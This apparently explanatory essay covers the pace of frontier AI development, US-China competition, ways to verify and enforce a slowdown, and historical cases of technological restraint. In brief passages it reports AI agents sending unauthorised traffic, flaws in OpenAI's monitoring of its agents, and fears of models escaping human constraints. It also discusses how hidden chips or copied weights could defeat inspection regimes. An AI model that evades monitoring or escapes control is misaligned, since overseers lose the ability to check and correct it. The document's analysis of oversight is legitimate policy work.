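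In July, Hassabis suggested an industry-wide body that would both test frontier models before release and eventually be able to coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Shared tests are fairly ordinary standard-setting, but a joint decision to stop training would need protection from antitrust law, which the government could provide through legislation or by ordering the slowdown itself. Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a private pact but not to a limit set by the government, so it is a poor excuse for doing nothing.

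### How long could America slow alone?

A law would solve the problem among American companies but not with China. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. A lead here means the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present level.

Estimates of that lead are fairly close, though they rest on different kinds of evidence. In November, Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He knows his own company's unreleased models but has to guess at his competitors'. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared published models using an index that combines many tests. It found that since 2023, Chinese models had taken an average of 7 months to match each American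 score, with a range of 4 to 14. Gan's model of pacing uses a lead of 12 months.

The length of the lead determines how much a country can slow. Suppose the rival continues at full speed. The number of months before it draws level is:

| Lead | Front-runner stops | Front-runner goes at half the rival's speed | Front-runner goes at three-quarters of the rival's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 |
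| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

When its rival catches up, a front-runner that slowed down will have delayed its own progress by exactly the length of its lead. Slowing gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay.

Anthropic's six weeks therefore use up almost half of its three-month lead over American rivals, but only 12% to 23% of its 6-to-12-month lead over China. Anthropic loses slightly less than this because its smaller projects continue.

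Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. But by his own estimate of the American lead over China, the United States could gain at most one year by slowing down alone, and perhaps only six months. For a second year, China would have to slow down too, or American officials would have to accept falling behind.

The real lead could be longer than public models suggest, since companies use their best systems internally before selling them. Some Chinese progress may also depend on American progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of training on the outputs of their models, and companies that rely on copying will slow down when they have less to copy. In that case, the United States would lose less of its lead during a pause than the table implies. But anyone who stole the numbers that make up a frontier model would eliminate the lead immediately.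 Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers, partly to prevent such theft.

People also disagree about how much it would matter if the rival caught up. If capabilities keep growing as fast as METR estimates, a lead of 6 to 12 months means having a model whose time horizon is 3 to 10 times as long as the rival's. That would matter a great deal in a cyberwar. It matters less to someone who expects AI to spread through the economy slowly, or who thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it.

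### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump has rejected slowing down. He told reporters in September that the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes", explaining that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". According to the Los Angeles Times, he believes fears about AI are overblown. His government's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. In the two-player game, he is the doubter who still values racing alone at 4.

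His statement is also in some tension with his policy. If the United States really is far ahead, it can slow down more than a country that is barely in front and still stay ahead. Its lead is a reason not to slow down only to someone who sees no danger in going fast.

Nevertheless, when Xi Jinping came to Washington on a state visit in September, he and Trump agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauded, and later issued an accord that favours outside evaluators. A hotline would not slow AI development, but it could stop one government from mistaking an escaped swarm of agents for a deliberate attack, and it would give officials some practice in believing each other.

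The Chinese government complains that Americans are following a "Cold War playbook". A proposal like Amodei's would understandably attract that charge, because he wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on exports of advanced chips. Chinese leaders have presented themselves as favouring cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He was calling for AI to be shared more widely rather than developed more slowly.

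ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". If both sides halve their speed, the gap between their capabilities stays the same.

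That may be why China would refuse, since a speed limit that preserves the gap would keep it in second place. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to the leader but only 1.5 to the follower, while racing as the other slows down is worth 2 to either. The follower will then race even if it fully trusts the leader to slow down. An agreement would have to offer China more, such as better access to chips or to the benefits of the most advanced models. But every chip the United States supplied would shorten the lead that lets it slow down alone.

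The follower might also change its mind if the danger looked worse. In September, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment" as the American executives. Two months later Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. An essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and such warnings also support Beijing's claim to a larger role in writing global rules. But a follower that believes it could lose control of its own AI has less reason to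 race, even if slowing down leaves it second.

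## Could a slowdown be checked and enforced?

Rivals who don't trust each other will slow down only if each can check on the others. Inspectors could count chips and find large data centres fairly easily. They would have more trouble telling what the chips are doing, and far more trouble finding out what researchers have learned.

### From the chip factory to the finished model

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how inspectors could track AI chips from the factory onwards. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their plan relies on the small number of companies that produce the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines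 that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the supply of fast memory. Inspectors at those plants could record every chip before it left. They would miss chips from any plant outside the system, and China is developing its own supply chain.

Once a company sells a chip, inspectors depend on serial numbers, sales records and advance notice of each move to track it. Chips sold before a register existed are harder to trace. Registering only new chips wouldn't be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

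Inspectors can also look for buildings that use a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts. The table combines Scher and colleagues' view of how easily inspectors could find a group of H100s with the time that group would need for two sizes of training run, if the chips ran at half their top speed. The smaller run, 10^24 arithmetic operations, is the largest that the draft agreement would normally allow. The larger, 10^27, is what GPT-5 would have needed if OpenAI had kept enlarging its models as fast as before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

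| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Can inspectors find them? | Time for 10^24 | Time for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Easily | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | With difficulty | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | With great difficulty | 2 years | 2,000 years |

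Nobody could finish the larger run in a useful time on a group of chips small enough to hide. But 1,000 chips, which inspectors might not find, could finish the smaller one in 12 days. A limit on the very largest training runs is therefore much easier to enforce than a low limit. This would change if developers learned to train one large model across many small sites.

Inside a known data centre, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than serving customers did, so inspectors could insist on connections too slow for training. They could also measure power and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from serving customers, because the model spends much of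 that training producing practice answers, much as it would answer customers.

A finished model is a file, and one made of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can test a model that a company shows them, but they can't find out whether somebody has copied it by counting chips.

### Why ideas are harder to track

A chip costs about $30,000, needs electricity, lasts a few years and can be in only one place, while a better training method costs almost nothing to copy and never wears out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

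Inspectors could monitor AI researchers and engineers instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track that many. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. A large secret project would need many skilled people and probably attract attention, but a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach unnoticed.

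### What the draft agreement would do

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. The main terms are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
- Runs above 10^22 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.
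- Within 120 days, owners must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Governments must update their registers of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.
- Chip factories must accept monitoring or stop making AI chips.
- Governments must restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on more efficient AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, may continue.
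- A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours once the coalition's council approves, up to 20 times a year.

Members of a slowdown agreement would respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Keeping chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

The training limit is lower than the amount of computation some developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3×10^24 operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They set the limit low because they consider a limit that is too high much more dangerous than one that is too low.

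Scher and colleagues also give a reason for acting early. Once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, inspectors have to monitor all chip use, which is far more invasive than monitoring new training. In August 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That is no longer a safe assumption, since agents now complete many of OpenAI's research tasks unaided. The same agreement would be harder to enforce today than when they wrote it, even though the chip supply chain is still concentrated.

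### Objections to the draft

The inspection rule has a serious gap because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. They are the council's two initial members, and the council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, allows an inspection to go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Blocking an inspection would at least arouse suspicion, and under the draft both countries would keep using their own satellites and spies.

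Another problem is how quickly a country could break out of the agreement. The draft lets members keep their chips, and 100,000 H100s can exceed the training limit in an afternoon. Building superintelligence would take much longer, but the other members might still have little time to react. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled their chips and factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic about monitoring.

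The restrictions on research are the hardest part to accept. Chinese and American officials could interview each other's researchers, though the researchers' own government could supervise. Governments would also monitor where some researchers work. Such rules might violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

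Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power with very little public oversight. That is a good reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will see a definite loss of freedom to guard against a danger that may not be real. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will to adopt these measures does not exist.

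### How better methods erode a limit

Scher and colleagues included the restrictions on research because a limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. If methods become r times as efficient each year, after t years a developer can achieve r^t times as much with the same compute. They use a 2024 estimate that r is about 3, which means efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months.

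A comparison of two models gives a similar rate. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer. That comes to roughly 2×10^25 operations if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, was generally better and took about a seventh of the compute to train. A sevenfold gain in 21 months is about threefold a year.

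The rate may be higher now. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not measure efficiency directly, but a member of METR's staff thinks efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration, as thezvi reports. If methods improve twice as fast as the 2024 estimate, r is 9. The same compute then achieves:

| Time since the limit began | Efficiency triples each year | Methods improve twice as fast |
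|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times as much | 9 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 81 times |
| 5 years | 243 times | 59,000 times |

The five-year figures are probably too high, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and a limit on compute would prevent many of these. Capable AI agents could speed progress up, however, by searching for improvements without any new training run. Even at the slower rate, after two years 16 H100s could do in under three months what takes them two years today. A fixed limit would become somewhat less effective over a year and almost useless over a decade, unless governments kept lowering it or stopped research into better methods.

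### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wants AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He compares these embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, and calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They can check things that satellites or a register of chips could not reveal, such as which experiments are running, how well a company monitors its agents and whether it follows its own safety rules.

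Outside testers used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the worst risks may arise during training and internal use. Testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

Anthropic now gives six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The restriction on model design matters for pacing because, without seeing the design,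 evaluators will find it hard to judge how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving.

OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks, and the two found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

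In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the agreements still fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

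Six people also can't read everything that a frontier company produces. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that whatever they don't have time to review will go unexamined. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that even OpenAI's own engineers, who saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

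Evaluators who find a problem can warn the company or publish their findings, but they can't stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor who can. They also want each company to publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. If a company builds a new model every two months and checking each one takes three, its evaluators fall further behind with every model.

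The companies choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason not to offend them. Evaluations also require the companies to grant access, so they offer no protection against a secret project.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

Regulators could extend the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for powerful new models. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), he compares the wait to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

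The effect depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it makes research s times as fast as the old model did, and the company waits w days while the old model carries on. If the next project takes longer than the wait, the company loses

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 45 days, and Anthropic's own 14-day version delays it by a week. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait delays the next model by 81 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when people worried about recursive self-improvement want it to. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four new models a year, while a 14-day wait allows 26.

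Embedded evaluators could check much of this from records of which models researchers and agents use, but outside observers can't tell a new model doing AI research from an old model answering customers. The rule also needs to define "new model", since companies often improve a model in small steps, and "help", since a model might write ordinary software that researchers later use or produce text that becomes training data. The wait doesn't restrict models that have already passed it, so research could keep speeding up as people learn to use those models better.

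### Perplexity as a shared limit

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes measuring models by what they have learned instead of how much compute they used. He suggests common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. One possible condition for crossing them is finding a replacement for monitoring models' written reasoning.

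A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over the whole text

A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI measures its models on a private collection of its own code. The third column converts its scores into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming it uses natural logarithms:

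| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that better training methods don't weaken it. A limit of 0.70 still applies to a developer that reaches that score with a tenth of the compute. Developers can also estimate when they will reach the limit, because the score falls fairly predictably during training. But nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next ones will be. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

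The biggest weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between came from reinforcement learning and letting models reason before they answer. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of that progress.

Comparing companies is also difficult, as Microsoft's AI chief has objected, partly because models divide up text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their averages per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. Differences in training data are harder to correct for, because a model that has seen a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's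 code better without being more capable in general. An independent tester would need a secret set of texts that no developer had trained on, and would have to run the test itself, since a developer near the limit would have a reason to report a worse score.

### Published models and small developers

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once people have copies, evaluators can't monitor how they use them and regulators can't impose a waiting period. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public. Their limit on further training, 10^23 operations, would prevent only large changes, because smaller ones need far less compute.

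Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether open-weight developers would accept a limit on perplexity. Their models would be easier to check than other developers' in one respect, since outsiders could test a published model without permission. But the test would have to be run before publication to be useful.

A slowdown can affect which models people publish next, but not the ones they already have. If Chinese developers stay about seven months behind American ones and keep publishing their models, any ability American companies hold back may be freely available within a year.

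Small developers are a problem mainly if the limits have to keep falling. The draft agreement does not restrict them at first, because a run of 10^22 operations takes 16 H100s about a week and few individuals own that many. But if efficiency triples each year, regulators would have to cut that threshold by a factor of 81 over four years to keep supervising the same level of capability. The same 16 chips could then cross it in about two hours, and inspectors would have to approve student projects. Home computers might eventually become powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

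### What inspectors could verify now

A slowdown in which large data centres switch off would be the easiest to verify. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown by checking power use and visiting the sites, without learning any secrets. It would also be the most disruptive kind of slowdown, since customers would lose the models they use today.

A pause that stops the largest training runs but lets companies keep serving customers is harder to check. Within one country, embedded evaluators could check it now if companies gave them full records of how they use their chips. This would take more evaluators than the six at Anthropic, and somebody would need the authority to act on what they found. They could also check a waiting period. Between the United States and China, each country would have to let the other's inspectors stay inside its data centres, with cameras and meters. The equipment exists,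 but each side would risk exposing commercial and military secrets.

New tools could make that less intrusive. Chips could have built-in mechanisms that report what the chips are doing or shut them down if someone misuses them. Scher and colleagues expect versions secure enough to resist a government to take two to five years to develop, and more time to install. A shared perplexity limit needs new tests that work across companies and a way to measure what reinforcement learning adds. Pacing based on evidence of safety needs the most new work, because nobody can yet reliably confirm that a model's goals are safe.

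Only a long halt would require governments to control research itself. A pause of about a year could still work if training became three times as efficient, particularly if the limit applied to the largest training runs and left some margin at the start. Over ten years, better methods would make dangerous training possible on computers that inspectors can't find. Governments would then have to restrict what researchers study and publish, or accept that the halt would eventually fail.

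## Have societies held back young technologies before?

Scientists and governments have held back several technologies, sometimes before anyone had a working version. In the clearest successes, people gave up a few experiments and carried on with the rest of their field. Societies have less often slowed a whole industry, and they gave up much more when they did.

### Asilomar, 1974 to 1975

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy DNA spliced together from different organisms. This recombinant DNA could lead to new drugs, but some biologists feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

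In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg's group had no power to enforce the request, but no laboratory is known to have ignored it.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained forbidden, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that scientists will sometimes accept prohibitions. In 1976 the National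 Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval. American regulators approved human insulin, the first drug made with recombinant DNA, in 1982, so the pause probably did patients very little harm.

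In 1974 there was almost no biotechnology industry to object to a pause, but the rules came under more strain once researchers had something to compete for. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, who were racing another team to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again.

No disaster followed, but that doesn't prove the precautions worked. Many biologists later concluded that the original danger had been small.

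### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other agent in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to learn how it could evolve. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers then agreed to stop such work for 60 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), but the pause lasted a year.

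Two years later, in October 2014, the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, after officials mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in federal laboratories. NIH stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. Case-by-case reviews replaced the pause in December 2017. Officials soon approved new flu experiments by the two teams whose work had started the dispute.

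Because these techniques were already well established, the pause had no effect on laboratories with other sources of money, and officials struggled to say which projects it covered. In 2016 NIH questioned a grant that supported research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, then accepted the grantee's argument that the experiments fell outside the pause.

Restrictions returned in 2025. NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments that July (Reason, 2025), and a year later the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited all federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent easier to transmit or helping it resist treatment, that qualify research as dangerous if they could seriously harm society. A researcher whose project unexpectedly meets this definition must stop at once and report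 it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, and the government says it would need new legislation to stop all of it. The government has some leverage, because institutions that take federal money must report any such research they do with other funds. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an American list of concern.

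According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officials would rather spend money on safer laboratories. Pausing research gave scientists and officials time to debate whether the knowledge is worth the risk, but it did not produce the evidence to settle the question, and they still disagree fourteen years after the first pause.

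### Editing future generations

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing cheap and fairly precise from 2012. Editing an adult's blood cells affects only that patient, but changes to an embryo can pass to later generations. In 2015 leading scientists asked their colleagues not to create edited babies, and an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to do so until the method was safe and had broad public support. Congress barred American regulators from considering applications for trials involving edited embryos.

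In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade this, but they carried weak penalties. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and none had publicly raised the alarm. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

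The scandal strengthened the restraint. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted it. Grace points out that countries have largely avoided genetically manipulating humans, even though it might make a country more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it.

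Most couples have little reason to want embryo editing, however, because clinics can usually screen embryos for a serious inherited disease and implant a healthy one. Commercial interest has grown, and in 2025 a start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The same year, three organisations working on cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium because the restraint of 2015 had never become a global ban.

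### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses just one of them. Proteins, for example, are made of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and crops might be unable to fight it off. Viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it either.

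Scientists first warned against making mirror organisms in 1992, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), but funders still paid for early work. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for projects that aimed to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells, the Congressional Research Service found.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several had once hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, according to JCVI, a genetics research institute. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working on a mirror cell until she studied the risks and changed course, Common Dreams reported.

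Institutions responded quickly. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's science advisers called for international red lines, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has supported a moratorium. The American ban on funding gain-of-function research, issued in July, covers mirror organisms. But there is still no binding global ban, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out.

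The case for acting this early on mirror life is unusually strong. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that there may be few reliable warning signs and that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects somebody else is trying. Biologists can infer much of the danger from ordinary bacteria, whereas Collingridge thought people rarely know enough about a young technology to justify controlling it. Some researchers nonetheless think it is too soon to raise the alarm, and nobody can confirm the worst predictions without making the organism.

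Supporters also disagree about where to stop. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, wants to halt research early enough that criminals could never complete the remaining steps to a mirror organism, even if that means losing some useful science. Gérard Escher, in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), prefers a few clear, narrow red lines. Mirror molecules make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so a wide ban would hurt patients.

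Meanwhile, related research is bringing mirror cells closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota used non-living parts to assemble a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Building an ordinary living cell from scratch is a first step towards building a mirror one, though this cell isn't fully alive or made of mirror molecules.

No group is known to be building a mirror organism, and Ireland reports estimates of 10 to 30 years before one is possible. That researchers have held back for two years is therefore weak evidence that they will still do so once a well-equipped laboratory could succeed.

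### Nuclear power after the money was spent

Many countries already had working reactors when they turned against nuclear power. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary by Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, reports that each doubling of capacity at first cut construction costs by a steady proportion. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs. Fewer plants meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, so restricting the technology's use also slowed its development.

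Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany decided on a phase-out in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and finished it in 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that resisting nuclear power costs some countries $1 billion to $10 billion a year and causes 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. Many of those deaths come from air pollution, because coal power stations replaced the reactors.

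These decisions show that a democracy can close a mature industry despite large sunk investments, but not that it will choose wisely. Korzekwa notes that Chernobyl was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them. Both countries could also burn other fuels or import electricity, including from French reactors.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

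Bill Joy cited the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and little use for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but included no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty but expanded its programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

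The United States did restrain itself on biological weapons, but this did not persuade its main rival to stop. The weapons were also easy to hide, because the same equipment makes vaccines. A frontier data centre is harder to hide, though its chips also have harmless uses.

### How researchers chose their cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* openly looked for cases of restraint, where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It then studied the most promising cases in detail. Cases chosen this way can show that restraint is possible and how it works, but not how often it fails.

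The project has investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (here meaning reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place after regulators had approved several vaccines.

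Professional norms mattered a great deal in both cases. A drug company that infected volunteers without approval would have lost its standing in medicine. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. But norms can weaken suddenly. After a climate journal's editor broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts.

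Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the comparison with AI is that cooling the planet might be worth trillions to humanity, but no company could collect that money. AI companies sell their product directly to customers, so they have a much stronger reason to continue.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has compiled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study. He argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is. People remember the weapons that countries built, but few have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. When a government gives up a project, later observers may also assume that the project could never have worked.

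His most impressive figure is that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. Because the list includes nearly all such programmes, not just the abandoned ones, it gives a rough success rate. But some governments, including those of South Korea and Taiwan, stopped under pressure from the United States, which also protected them.

Other entries are less convincing. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries are at least as plausible a cause. French hovertrains were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among officials, and nuclear-powered aircraft because of cost as well as risk. Such cases show that no technology is inevitable, but they are little help to someone who wants to stop one that works and makes money.

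The list also leaves out how many technologies people seriously considered holding back, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. If they succeeded with 160, the rate would be 50% out of 320 technologies considered, but only 1% out of 16,000. Maas is probably right that many cases of restraint are missing from the record, but so are many failed attempts at it.

### Did early restraint last longer?

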